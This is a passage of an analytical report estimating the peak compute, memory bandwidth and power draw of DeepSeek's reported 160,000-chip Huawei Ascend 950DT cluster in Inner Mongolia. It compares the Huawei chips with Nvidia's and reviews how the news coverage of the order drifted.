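# Estimating the compute and power of DeepSeek's planned 160,000-chip Huawei cluster

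## What DeepSeek is reported to plan, and the units for measuring it

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. On paper, those chips would match roughly 65,000 to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts most often use for comparison. The Huawei chips and the servers and switches around them would draw about 250 to 290 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling.

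Both ranges come from multiplying 160,000 chips by per-chip figures of about 0.8 to 1.0 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and about 1.56 to 1.81 kilowatts. The chip count is less certain than the per-chip figures because neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed it.

The plan would be a large change for DeepSeek, which became known in early 2025 for an open language model that rivalled leading American ones, reportedly with a fraction of the computing resources (Oladimeji, 2026, *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*). DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*, and the reported Huawei order is for about 78 times as many. American export rules keep Nvidia's most capable chips out of China, so Huawei's Ascend family is one of the few options at this scale.

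### The two Bloomberg reports

Bloomberg first reported on 30 July 2026 (31 July in China), citing people familiar with the project, that DeepSeek wanted to add one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of computing capacity in Ulanqab, a city about 350 kilometres northwest of Beijing. Two of those people said the company was pushing to have at least part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), published by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The choice of chip was still unclear. A 1 GW site would be far larger than any a Chinese company was then operating, though smaller than the American projects of 3 and 5 GW. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

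According to TechNode (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 September that DeepSeek plans to deploy at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for inference, which means running finished models to answer users. DeepSeek reportedly has no current plans to train models on them. The chips would fill only part of a site meant to reach gigawatt scale. Outlook Business added that Huawei designed the 950DT for more demanding work than DeepSeek plans, and that Huawei's limited output could extend delivery beyond a year.

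Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The many later articles, in English and Chinese, repeat Bloomberg's figure of 160,000 without a source of their own, so together they count as one piece of evidence. On 13 October, 凤凰网's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026) still attributed "at least 160,000" to people familiar with the matter. No confirmation from either company is known as of early December 2026.

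### What DeepSeek itself has shown

The evidence for the site is stronger than the evidence for the chip order. In April 2026, three months before Bloomberg's first report, DeepSeek advertised its first jobs in Ulanqab. It was looking for a senior delivery manager and a senior operations engineer for data centers, according to the news agency 香港中通社 in *DeepSeek擬在內蒙古建大型AI數據中心* (2026). CnTechPost, in *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026), concluded from the advertisements alone that the company was going to build there.

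In the summer, in *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure*, Ma described a notice on DeepSeek's website seeking electrical, cooling, energy and civil engineers for large-scale data center construction in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab. TechNode found that the listings range from megawatt-scale rooms to gigawatt-scale campuses. In one of them, DeepSeek told applicants that they would help build a gigawatt-scale campus, which is close to a first-hand statement of the site's size. The job could be in any of the three cities, so the listing does not show that the campus is in Ulanqab, and it does not mention a chip.

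An article on the Ulanqab city government's website described DeepSeek as having already arrived, and the city's data bureau listed it with Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu among firms with model-training projects there, according to 虎嗅网's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026). 虎嗅网 infers that DeepSeek had probably been renting other companies' machine rooms in the city and now wants its own. If so, the bureau was referring to training in the rented rooms, which does not contradict Bloomberg's "inference only".

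DeepSeek told customers that a shortage of high-end computing power was limiting the throughput of its V4-Pro model, and that it expected to cut the model's price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in volume, as CBINEWS reported in *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). So DeepSeek is counting on Ascend 950 hardware, though not necessarily on 160,000 chips of its own.

### What remains unknown, and how the story drifted

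Nobody has said publicly whether DeepSeek has signed a contract, what it would pay, when the chips would arrive, or who would make the hardware for the rest of the site. It is also unclear what the 1 GW figure covers. Bloomberg's sources described DeepSeek both building its own facilities and leasing capacity from others. 虎嗅网 took the figure to cover both, while 香港中通社 described the leased capacity as additional to DeepSeek's own data center. If 虎嗅网 is right, DeepSeek's own data center could be well under 1 GW.

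Retelling has blurred several other points:

- The News International, in *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026), has "at least 160,000" in its text and "more than 160,000" in its subheading.
- "One of the largest known" Ascend clusters became simply the largest in the headline of 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), though not in the article beneath it.
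- Data Center Map's *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, a directory entry, gives the 1 GW plan as plain fact and credits unnamed sources only for the opening date.
- 虎嗅网, in *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026), valued the chips at more than 40 billion yuan, from a quoted price of at least 250,000 yuan each, and warned that the final price was not public. A month later the 13 October headline had DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, already pouring 40 billion into the city.

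The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* credits Bloomberg with the news of a large order but states that neither the size of the order nor the chip model "has been disclosed". DeepSeek and Huawei have disclosed nothing, but Bloomberg reported both details. The Next Web may have been working from an early or partial version of Bloomberg's report. It is still the most careful of the retellings about what nobody has confirmed.

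DeepSeek’s project can also be confused with a separate campus in the same city, which the energy company Envision Group opened on 6 August with a planned capacity of 2 GW. The Global Times article *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) covers both projects.

"At least 160,000" is best treated as a planning figure that someone close to the project gave to a careful news organisation. The cluster could end up larger, since the sources described the figure as a minimum, but it could also be smaller or delayed, since it depends on chips that Huawei has yet to make.

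### Units of compute

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying and adding numbers, and their makers rate them in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is 10^12 operations per second, a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is 10^15, and an exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) is 10^18, so a thousand chips rated at 1 PFLOPS each total 1 EFLOPS.

A chip's rated speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes, measured in bits. Uptime Institute likens precision to the number of decimal places in a calculation. AI work mostly uses BF16, FP8 and FP4, which have 16, 8 and 4 bits. Shorter numbers need less memory and circuitry, so halving the length typically doubles the speed. An H100, for example, peaks at about 989 TFLOPS in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8. A PFLOPS figure given without its format can therefore be off by a factor of two or four.

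Sparsity can add another factor of two to a chip's quoted speed. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros fall in a fixed pattern, such as two in every group of four, and manufacturers often quote the resulting speed. Nvidia's headline FP8 figure for the H100 is 3,958 TFLOPS with sparsity, twice the 1,979 TFLOPS it reaches when it does every multiplication, which is called the dense peak. Most models do not have their zeros in the required pattern, so the dense peak is the fairer figure to compare.

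The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit for comparing the computing power of different chips. The research group Epoch AI uses it in its database of AI data centers. *Largest AI Data Center* describes the method, which divides a chip's maximum 8-bit rating by the H100's dense rating of 1,979 TFLOPS. A chip with a dense FP8 peak of 1,000 TFLOPS counts as 0.505 H100e, so 160,000 of them count as about 81,000 H100e. If each chip's peak is 804 TFLOPS, the total falls to 65,000 H100e.

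Epoch AI has also applied the method to the 950DT itself. In its *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a Huawei campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, one unfinished building is projected to add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW of computing equipment by early 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives the number of chips behind that projection as 75,600, which works out to 0.49 H100e and 1.79 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 160,000 chips would come to about 78,000 H100e and 286 MW, near the top of both opening ranges. However, Epoch AI inferred from timing that the building would hold the 950DT and not a sister chip, and like everyone else it relies on published specifications rather than measurements of a running cluster.

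### Memory and the two stages of inference

A fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor in the same package. HBM has two main ratings, capacity and bandwidth. Capacity, in gigabytes (GB), determines how large a model fits. CBINEWS reports that the 950DT has 144 GB. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 1,000 GB in FP8, so its parameters alone would need seven such chips, or four in FP4. Bandwidth, in terabytes per second (TB/s), determines how quickly the processor can read the memory.

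Inference has two stages, and the stage determines whether a chip's compute or its bandwidth limits the speed. In prefill, the model reads the user's prompt and can process all its tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and it can't start a token until it has finished the previous one.

A hypothetical example shows how much the stages differ. A model with 50 billion parameters in FP8, which occupy 50 GB, runs on a single chip with 1 PFLOPS of compute and 4 TB/s of bandwidth. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 100 billion operations.

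- **Prefill of a 10,000-token prompt:** the arithmetic comes to 10^15 operations and takes a full second at peak speed. Reading the parameters from memory takes 50 GB / 4 TB/s, or 0.0125 seconds. Compute is the limit.
- **Decode of one token for one user:** the arithmetic takes 0.0001 seconds, but the chip still has to read all 50 GB, which takes 0.0125 seconds. Bandwidth is the limit. The user gets at most 80 tokens a second, and the processor sits idle more than 99% of the time.

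Operators recover much of the idle time by serving many users together. If 100 people are waiting for their next token, the chip can serve them all by reading the parameters once, and the arithmetic then takes 0.01 seconds, nearly as long as the reading. The number of users in a batch is limited because the chip must also store and reread every conversation's context.

Large models run across many chips, so the network between them also matters. In a model of inference economics, Epoch AI found that the speed at which a language model can generate tokens rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes generation about 26% faster. Huawei addresses the network problem with the SuperPoD, a group of cabinets whose chips share one fast network. A SuperPoD for the Ascend 950 holds up to 8,192 chips, so 160,000 chips would fill about 19.5 SuperPoDs.

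The H100e scale measures compute but not memory. This matters because DeepSeek reportedly plans to use the chips for inference. The scale is a reasonable guide to how quickly the cluster could process prompts, but a poor guide to how quickly it could generate answers.

### Units of power

A data center's power use can also be measured in two ways. IT power is what the computing equipment draws: the AI chips, the ordinary processors beside them, the network switches and the storage. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Dividing facility power by IT power gives the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which cannot be less than 1. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 draws 120 MW from the grid.

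Epoch AI estimates the power a cluster needs from the grid by multiplying the chip's rated power, the number of chips, an allowance for the rest of the computing equipment, and the PUE. For Nvidia's H100 servers, the allowance is 1.82. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so its IT power is about 1.27 kilowatts. At a PUE of 1.2, its facility power is about 1.53 kilowatts, more than twice the chip's rated power.

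Epoch AI estimates that 99 AI data centers have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, an average PUE of 1.3. Ulanqab's PUE should be lower. Its average temperature is about 4 degrees Celsius, so outside air can do much of the cooling, and China's central planners have called for a PUE below 1.2 at data centers in Inner Mongolia, according to The Energy Mag. The power figures are for capacity, meaning the most a site can draw. Actual consumption typically averages 60 to 80% of capacity because some machines are idle or under repair.

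The "one gigawatt" in the July report could mean IT power or facility power, and it is unclear from the retellings which is meant. If it is facility power, a PUE of 1.2 leaves about 833 MW for the computing equipment.

### Why the number of chips says little

A cluster's chip count is a poor measure of its compute because chips differ so much. Based on the range given in the opening, 160,000 H100s would have two to two and a half times the peak compute of DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Huawei chips. Newer chips don't always have more compute, either. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to add about 23,000 H100e with 29,800 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips. That is 0.77 H100e per chip, compared with 0.49 for the newer 950DT.

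The scale compares only peak 8-bit arithmetic, which is not enough to judge whether the 950DT is the worse chip for DeepSeek's purpose. A chip for serving models may be worth choosing for its memory, its network or its speed in 4-bit formats. An estimate of what DeepSeek would be getting therefore needs at least each chip's dense peak in a stated format, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and power draw.

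## Peak compute: which chip figures to use and what 160,000 chips add up to

Huawei has published three sets of figures for the Ascend 950DT, and the highest is about a quarter above the lowest. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would therefore total between 129 and 160 EFLOPS in FP8, or 65,000 to 81,000 H100e. The best single estimate is probably 147 EFLOPS (74,000 H100e), which uses the figures for the chips in Huawei's 64-chip cabinets. DeepSeek seems more likely to buy those cabinets than Huawei's smaller servers.

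### Three sets of figures for one chip

The oldest figures come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech that Eric Xu, then one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave at a Huawei conference in September 2025. He said the 950DT would deliver 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4, with 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. He gave these figures more than a year before the chip's planned release in the fourth quarter of 2026.

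The other two sets are for machines that contain the chip. For the liquid-cooled cabinet of its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which holds 64 chips, Huawei lists a combined peak of 58.8 PFLOPS in FP8, 114.1 in FP4 and 31.1 in BF16. The Atlas 650E is an air-cooled server with eight chips, and Huawei rates it at 6.43, 12.48 and 3.40 PFLOPS in the same three formats. Dividing by the number of chips makes the three sets comparable:

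| Per chip | September 2025 roadmap | Atlas 950 cabinet | Atlas 650E server |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak | 1.00 PFLOPS | 0.92 PFLOPS | 0.80 PFLOPS |
| FP4 peak | 2.00 PFLOPS | 1.78 PFLOPS | 1.56 PFLOPS |
| BF16 peak | not given | 0.486 PFLOPS | 0.425 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 144 GB | 96 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 2 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s | 0.78 TB/s, or 1.68 TB/s in a pair of servers |

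Compared with the roadmap, compute is 8% lower in the cabinet and 20% lower in the server. Memory is a third lower in both, and memory bandwidth matches the roadmap.

Huawei's "FP8" covers three 8-bit formats: ordinary FP8; MXFP8, in which blocks of numbers share a scaling factor; and Huawei's own HiF8. The chip has the same rated speed in all three. The FP4 figures are for the 4-bit counterpart of MXFP8. Huawei does not mention sparsity with any of these figures, so the calculations here treat them as dense peaks.

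### What is in the chip

The 950DT has a sister chip, the 950PR, with the same compute dies (a die is a single piece of silicon) but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and gave it up to 128 GB of cheaper, slower memory, with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s. It designed the 950DT for decode and training, which need more bandwidth. An operator could buy both and split the work. The reports of DeepSeek's order mention only the 950DT, so DeepSeek would either run both prefill and decode on it or use other hardware for prefill.

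Each chip has two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, compared with two of about 665 square millimetres each in Huawei's previous flagship, the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to improve yield, the share of dies that are usable, because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The new chip also has two dies that handle input and output.

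In their full configuration, the compute dies contain 36 cores. Each core has one Cube unit, which multiplies matrices, and two Vector units, which process lists of numbers element by element. The Cube units supply nearly all of the chip's peak compute, and matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model.

### Why the figures differ

The likely reason is that Huawei sells the 950DT in several grades. Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a set of reference notes on Huawei's AI chips, cites a Huawei white paper that lists versions with 36, 32 or 28 working cores and either 144 or 96 GB of memory. Chipmakers often grade chips this way because they can switch off a few faulty cores and still sell the die. The top grade reaches 1,034 TFLOPS in FP8, close to Xu's round figure of 1 PFLOPS.

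Lockwood gives no speeds for the two lower grades of the 950DT, but he gives them for the 950PR, which has the same compute dies. The 950PR reaches 919 TFLOPS in FP8 with 32 cores and 804 TFLOPS with 28. Sixty-four chips at 919 TFLOPS total 58.8 PFLOPS, Huawei's figure for the cabinet, and eight at 804 TFLOPS total 6.43 PFLOPS, its figure for the server. The FP4 and BF16 figures also match to within 0.1%.

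The cabinet very probably holds 32-core chips and the server 28-core chips, though Huawei does not give core counts for either machine. Using 36-core chips at lower clock speeds could produce the same totals, but it would be a strange coincidence if the chips in both machines then exactly matched the speeds of grades Huawei already lists. All three grades also work out to 28.7 TFLOPS per core, so the number of cores is enough to explain the whole gap.

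It is less clear why Huawei would put the lower grades in its main products. The obvious guess is low yield. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that Huawei's older Ascend 910B had fewer cores than the original 910 and judged that limited yield or capacity was the likely cause.

CSET also found that a quarter of the 910B's official speed gain, or about 20 of 80 TFLOPS, seemed to come from a change in how Huawei calculates peak performance. Peak figures for the 950 series need similar care. Lockwood notes that the 950PR's peaks combine the Cube and Vector units, whereas the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS includes only its matrix units.

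The Cube and Vector units' contributions can be separated. A Cube unit's speed doubles each time the numbers halve in length. If the Vector units contribute the same amount in every format, the difference between the 32-core chip's FP8 peak (919 TFLOPS) and its BF16 peak (486 TFLOPS) must equal the Cube units' BF16 speed, 433 TFLOPS. Their FP8 speed is then 866 TFLOPS, and the Vector units supply the other 53. As a check, the same method gives an FP4 peak of 4 × 433 + 53 = 1,785 TFLOPS, compared with the listed 1,784.

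A strict comparison of matrix arithmetic would count only the matrix units in both Huawei's chips and the H100. That would lower the cluster's total by about 6%, to 70,000 H100e using the cabinet's figure or 61,000 using the server's. The totals below use Huawei's published peaks because H100e is by convention a ratio of manufacturers' ratings.

The lower grade of the 950PR has an eighth less memory capacity and bandwidth than the higher grade, as it would if Huawei had left out one memory module in eight. The lower grade of the 950DT has a third less capacity but the same bandwidth. That would fit a chip with the same number of memory stacks but fewer layers in each, though Huawei has not confirmed this. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs that use Chinese-made memory in 2026 to be the 96 GB version.

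The link speeds probably differ only because a single server uses fewer of each chip's ports. The white paper lists 18 ports per chip with a combined 2,016 GB/s, counting both directions, or 112 GB/s per port. In a single eight-chip server, seven ports are enough to connect each chip directly to the other seven, and 7 × 112 is the 784 GB/s that Huawei lists. In a pair of servers, each chip has 15 neighbours, and 15 × 112 is 1,680 GB/s.

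### Multiplying by 160,000

Each total is the per-chip figure multiplied by 160,000. The cabinet's 58.8 PFLOPS divided by its 64 chips and multiplied by 160,000 is 147,000 PFLOPS, or 147 EFLOPS. Dividing that by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS gives about 74,000 H100e. Memory totals are in petabytes (PB), or millions of gigabytes.

| 160,000 chips | September 2025 roadmap | Atlas 950 cabinet | Atlas 650E server |
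|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak | 160 EFLOPS | 147 EFLOPS | 129 EFLOPS |
| FP4 peak | 320 EFLOPS | 285 EFLOPS | 250 EFLOPS |
| BF16 peak | not given | 78 EFLOPS | 68 EFLOPS |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 74,000 | 65,000 |
| Memory | 23.0 PB | 15.4 PB | 15.4 PB |
| Memory bandwidth | 640 PB/s | 640 PB/s | 640 PB/s |

If every chip were the white paper's top grade, the totals would be slightly above the roadmap column, at 165 EFLOPS in FP8 and 84,000 H100e, with 88 EFLOPS in BF16. All totals scale with the number of chips, so if DeepSeek received only 100,000 chips of the kind used in the cabinet, it would have 92 EFLOPS in FP8, 46,000 H100e and 9.6 PB of memory.

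Huawei's own claims support the estimate that a 950DT has about half the compute of an H100. Xu said a planned cluster of 950DTs would have more than 520,000 processors, 2.5 times as many as Colossus, which xAI built with Nvidia chips, but only 1.3 times the computing power. Each 950DT would therefore have 0.52 times the computing power of the average Nvidia processor in Colossus at the time. Dividing the roadmap's figure for the 950DT by the H100's gives 0.51.

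The cabinet column is the best guess for DeepSeek because the company seems likely to use SuperPoDs, which Huawei builds from cabinets. DeepSeek linked its promised price cut to the arrival of Ascend 950 SuperPoDs, and CBINEWS reports that DeepSeek and Huawei will define a SuperPoD together to make inference on long texts faster and cheaper.

The other columns are still possible. A jointly designed SuperPoD might use the 36-core chip with 144 GB. But Huawei markets the Atlas 650E specifically for running large models, which DeepSeek reportedly wants to do, and operators can install it without liquid cooling. No coverage of the order specifies a chip grade, so the estimate remains a range of 65,000 to 81,000 H100e.

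### By memory bandwidth, the cluster is more than twice as large

The H100 has 80 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with AI chips, lists the same figures for the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China and that DeepSeek used to train V3. Nvidia slowed the H800's links, which *SMC-AI* lists at 400 GB/s, to comply with export rules, but did not change the memory.

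DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would have 640 PB/s of memory bandwidth in total, as much as about 191,000 H100s at 3.35 TB/s each. Their compute would match that of 65,000 to 81,000 H100s.

Both figures are correct. They differ because Huawei's 950DT has less than half of the H100's FP8 throughput but 19% more memory bandwidth. An H100 can do about 590 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, while a 950DT from the cabinet can do about 230.

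Which matters more depends on how many users share a chip. The 50-billion-parameter model from the earlier example also fits on a single H100. Ignoring the memory traffic for each user's context, its time per token at peak speed is:

| Users in the batch | 950DT (cabinet grade) | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 milliseconds | 14.9 milliseconds |
| 100 | 12.5 milliseconds | 14.9 milliseconds |
| 300 | 32.6 milliseconds | 15.2 milliseconds |

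With up to about 115 users, the 950DT is limited by memory speed and is faster than the H100. Beyond that, it is limited by arithmetic speed, and from about 137 users the H100 is faster. With 300 users, the H100 is more than twice as fast. It is also more than twice as fast in prefill, processing a 10,000-token prompt in 0.51 seconds, compared with 1.09 seconds for the 950DT.

The 190,000 figure is an upper limit for the decode stage, not a forecast. The example leaves out context traffic, which favours the 950DT because it adds more memory reads than arithmetic. But a large model runs on many chips, and communication between them also takes time. By Epoch AI's cube-root rule, 19% more bandwidth makes generation only about 6% faster.

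The H100e scale doesn't account for memory bandwidth. If DeepSeek bought 160,000 950PRs with the same number of cores, the H100e total would be identical, but at 1.6 TB/s each, their combined bandwidth would be 256 PB/s, equal to that of only 76,000 H100s.

Comparisons with newer Nvidia chips also differ widely depending on whether they use compute or bandwidth. Epoch AI lists the B300 with a peak of 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4 and a bandwidth of 8 TB/s. DeepSeek's cluster would match about 18,000 to 24,000 B300s in FP4 compute but 80,000 in bandwidth.

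This imbalance suits what Huawei can obtain. Arithmetic speed depends heavily on how many transistors fit on the compute dies, and export controls keep SMIC, the Chinese company that makes those dies, from packing transistors as densely as Nvidia's supplier TSMC. Memory bandwidth comes mainly from the memory stacks beside the dies, so Huawei can raise it without a better manufacturing process for the dies if it can get enough memory.

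The Huawei chip also has an advantage over the H100 in memory capacity. The cluster's 15.4 PB equals the memory of 192,000 H100s, and 23.0 PB would equal that of 288,000.

### Cabinets and SuperPoDs

At 64 chips per cabinet, DeepSeek would need 2,500 compute cabinets. Each cabinet weighs 1.7 tonnes and also holds 16 ordinary processors, which makes 40,000 for the cluster. If DeepSeek chose the Atlas 650E instead, it would need 20,000 servers. At three servers per standard 42-unit rack, they would fill about 6,700 racks.

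It is harder to say how many SuperPoDs the cabinets would form, because Huawei has given two maximum sizes. Xu gave 8,192 chips in his keynote, but Huawei's product page now lists a maximum of 1,024, with configurations of 64 or 1,024. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would make about 19.5 SuperPoDs of 8,192 chips or about 156 of 1,024.

Huawei seems to have built only the smaller size so far. In July 2026 it exhibited a SuperPoD with 16 compute cabinets and 1,024 chips, which it said could expand to 8,192, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026) also describes the 1,024-chip version as the working machine and the 8,192-chip version as the full configuration, which Huawei had planned to sell from the fourth quarter of 2026. Until Huawei lists the larger version as a product, 156 groups of 1,024 chips is the safer count.

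The choice doesn't affect the cluster's peak compute, but it does affect how many chips can share the fastest network and how much other equipment the site needs. A full 8,192-chip SuperPoD has 128 compute cabinets and 32 communications cabinets and occupies 1,000 square metres. At that ratio, DeepSeek's 2,500 compute cabinets would need another 625 for communications, and all 3,125 would occupy about 19,500 square metres.

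Huawei has designed a much larger cluster, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster. Notebookcheck reported that it joins 64 full SuperPoDs, for a total of 524,288 chips in 10,240 cabinets. Xu put its peak at 524 EFLOPS in FP8, which is the roadmap's 1 PFLOPS per chip multiplied by the number of chips. With the chips now in the cabinet, the same design would reach 482 EFLOPS.

DeepSeek's reported order is about 31% of a SuperCluster, but it is still large by the standards of the white paper, which Lockwood summarises as supporting clusters of "over 128K chips". For inference, though, DeepSeek could divide the 160,000 chips among thousands of copies of a model that run independently, each with only enough chips to hold the model and serve its users.

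### Mistakes that change the answer

The easiest mistake to make is comparing one chip's FP4 speed with another's FP8 speed. The 950DT's 2 PFLOPS in FP4 almost exactly matches the H100's dense peak in FP8, so overlooking the formats makes the chips look equally fast and DeepSeek's cluster look equivalent to 162,000 H100s, which is twice the right answer. The H100 has no FP4 mode, so the two chips can't be compared like for like in that format.

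Huawei's marketing can cause this kind of confusion. Huawei advertised the Atlas 350, a card with a single 950PR, as delivering 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 and about 2.8 times the performance of Nvidia's H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). But the H20 is from the same generation as the H100 and also has no FP4 mode. Huawei must have used a number format with more bits for the Nvidia chip, or compared something other than peak speed.

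Mixing sparse and dense peaks causes an error in the other direction. Dividing the 950DT's 1 PFLOPS by the H100's sparse peak of 3,958 TFLOPS makes the cluster equivalent to only 40,000 H100s. With these two mistakes, estimates for the 160,000 chips can range from 40,000 to 162,000 H100s.

Sparsity also distorts comparisons between clusters. Notebookcheck wrote that Huawei's SuperCluster surpasses an Oracle cluster of 131,072 Nvidia B200s that delivers 2.4 zettaFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) in FP4. That is 18.3 PFLOPS per chip, about twice the B200's dense peak, so Oracle's figure almost certainly includes sparsity. The cluster's dense peak would then be about 1,200 EFLOPS. The SuperCluster's FP4 peak is about 1,000 EFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*, so it has more chips than Oracle's cluster but less FP4 compute.

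Rounding causes a smaller error. Huawei advertises "up to 1 EFLOPS" in FP8 for its 1,024-chip SuperPoD, but 16 cabinets at 58.8 PFLOPS each total 0.94 EFLOPS. Scaling the rounded figure up to 160,000 chips would add 9 EFLOPS to DeepSeek's total.

Both of Huawei's product pages list 96 GB of memory for the 950DT, but much of the coverage, including CBINEWS's report on DeepSeek's order, gives 144 GB. A trillion-parameter model in FP8 needs 11 chips to hold its parameters at 96 GB each, compared with seven at 144 GB. An eight-chip server with 96 GB chips has 768 GB, which is enough for an FP4 version of the model but not the FP8 version. A 64-chip cabinet easily holds the FP8 parameters with either memory size, but the 144 GB chips would leave about 60% more room for users' conversations.

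Huawei also advertises 256 TB of "unified global memory addressing" for the 1,024-chip SuperPoD. This figure is easy to mistake for the chips' own high-bandwidth memory, which totals only 98 TB at 96 GB per chip.

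## Power draw of the cluster and its share of the gigawatt site

The machines alone in DeepSeek's planned cluster would draw 250–290 MW. Networking, storage and cooling would raise the draw from the grid to roughly 310–430 MW. The best single estimate is about 340 MW, a third of the gigawatt that DeepSeek reportedly wants in Ulanqab.

### Counting from the cabinet and from the server

Huawei publishes power figures for machines that contain the 950DT but not for the chip alone. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct* noted that the company had not disclosed a thermal design power, the usual rating for a chip. Lockwood's notes on the Ascend 950 white paper give no wattage for the 950DT either. An estimate therefore has to start from a whole machine, and there are two to choose from:

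- **Atlas 950 cabinet:** Huawei lists about 100 kW for 64 chips, or 1.56 kW per chip. For 2,500 cabinets, that comes to 250 MW.
- **Atlas 650E server:** Huawei lists a maximum input of 14.5 kW for eight chips, or 1.81 kW per chip. For 20,000 servers, that comes to 290 MW.

Both figures are probably close to the most the machines can draw. The cabinet's feature list includes a "100 kW power supply", and the server has six 3 kW power modules, one of them a spare, so the other five can deliver 15 kW. Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* page lists the server at "~14.5 kW", which isn't labelled a maximum. If Huawei rounded the cabinet's figure to the nearest 10 kW, the first total could be from 238 to 263 MW.

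The server needs 0.25 kW more per chip than the cabinet, even though its chips are slower. The most likely cause is the fans. The extra power comes to 2 kW per server, or about 67 watts for each of its 30 fan modules. The difference can't come from the CPUs, because both machines have one for every four AI chips.

Air cooling also limits how tightly DeepSeek could pack the servers. 陶 (2026), in *曙光液冷“全家桶”亮相WAIC*, puts the limit of traditional air cooling at 15 to 20 kW per cabinet. Three Atlas 650E servers fit in a standard rack but would draw 43.5 kW. In an ordinary air-cooled hall, DeepSeek might be able to cool only one server per rack, so it would need 20,000 racks instead of the 6,700 it would need if space were the only limit. That makes the liquid-cooled cabinet the more likely choice for a new site of this size.

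### Why a chip rating would give too low a total

Tom's Hardware gives a rating of 600 watts for the Atlas 350, a card with a single 950PR, which is the closest figure to a rating for the chip itself. At 600 watts each, 160,000 chips would draw 96 MW, less than two fifths of the cabinet figure.

Part of the shortfall comes from using a different chip, with slower memory and only 28 working cores. More of it comes from what a card's power rating leaves out, such as the CPUs and their memory, network hardware, fans or pumps, and losses in the power supplies.

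Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies chip power by 1.74 to account for such equipment when the group has no better figure for the servers. This factor combines about 1.53 for the rest of the server with 1.14 for the rest of the computing equipment. It raises the estimate to 167 MW, still a third below the cabinet figure, so the 950DT probably draws well over 600 watts. If Huawei's cabinet has the same proportions as the Nvidia rack used to derive those factors, each 950DT draws about 1 kW. That is a rough guess, but the totals don't depend on it.

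### Network cabinets, storage and ordinary servers

The 250 and 290 MW totals cover only the machines that hold the AI chips, not the 625 communications cabinets that DeepSeek would need under Xu's SuperPoD design. These cabinets contain optical switches, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). Huawei uses electrical links within a cabinet but fibre between cabinets, because electrical signals degrade beyond about a metre.

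Huawei doesn't list the power of a communications cabinet. If each of the 625 drew as much as a compute cabinet, they would add 62.5 MW. The real figure is probably much lower, since an all-optical switch redirects light without converting it to an electrical signal and back. The transceivers at the ends of the fibres still make that conversion, and there can be many of them. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, counted 6,912 in Huawei's previous system, which has 384 chips.

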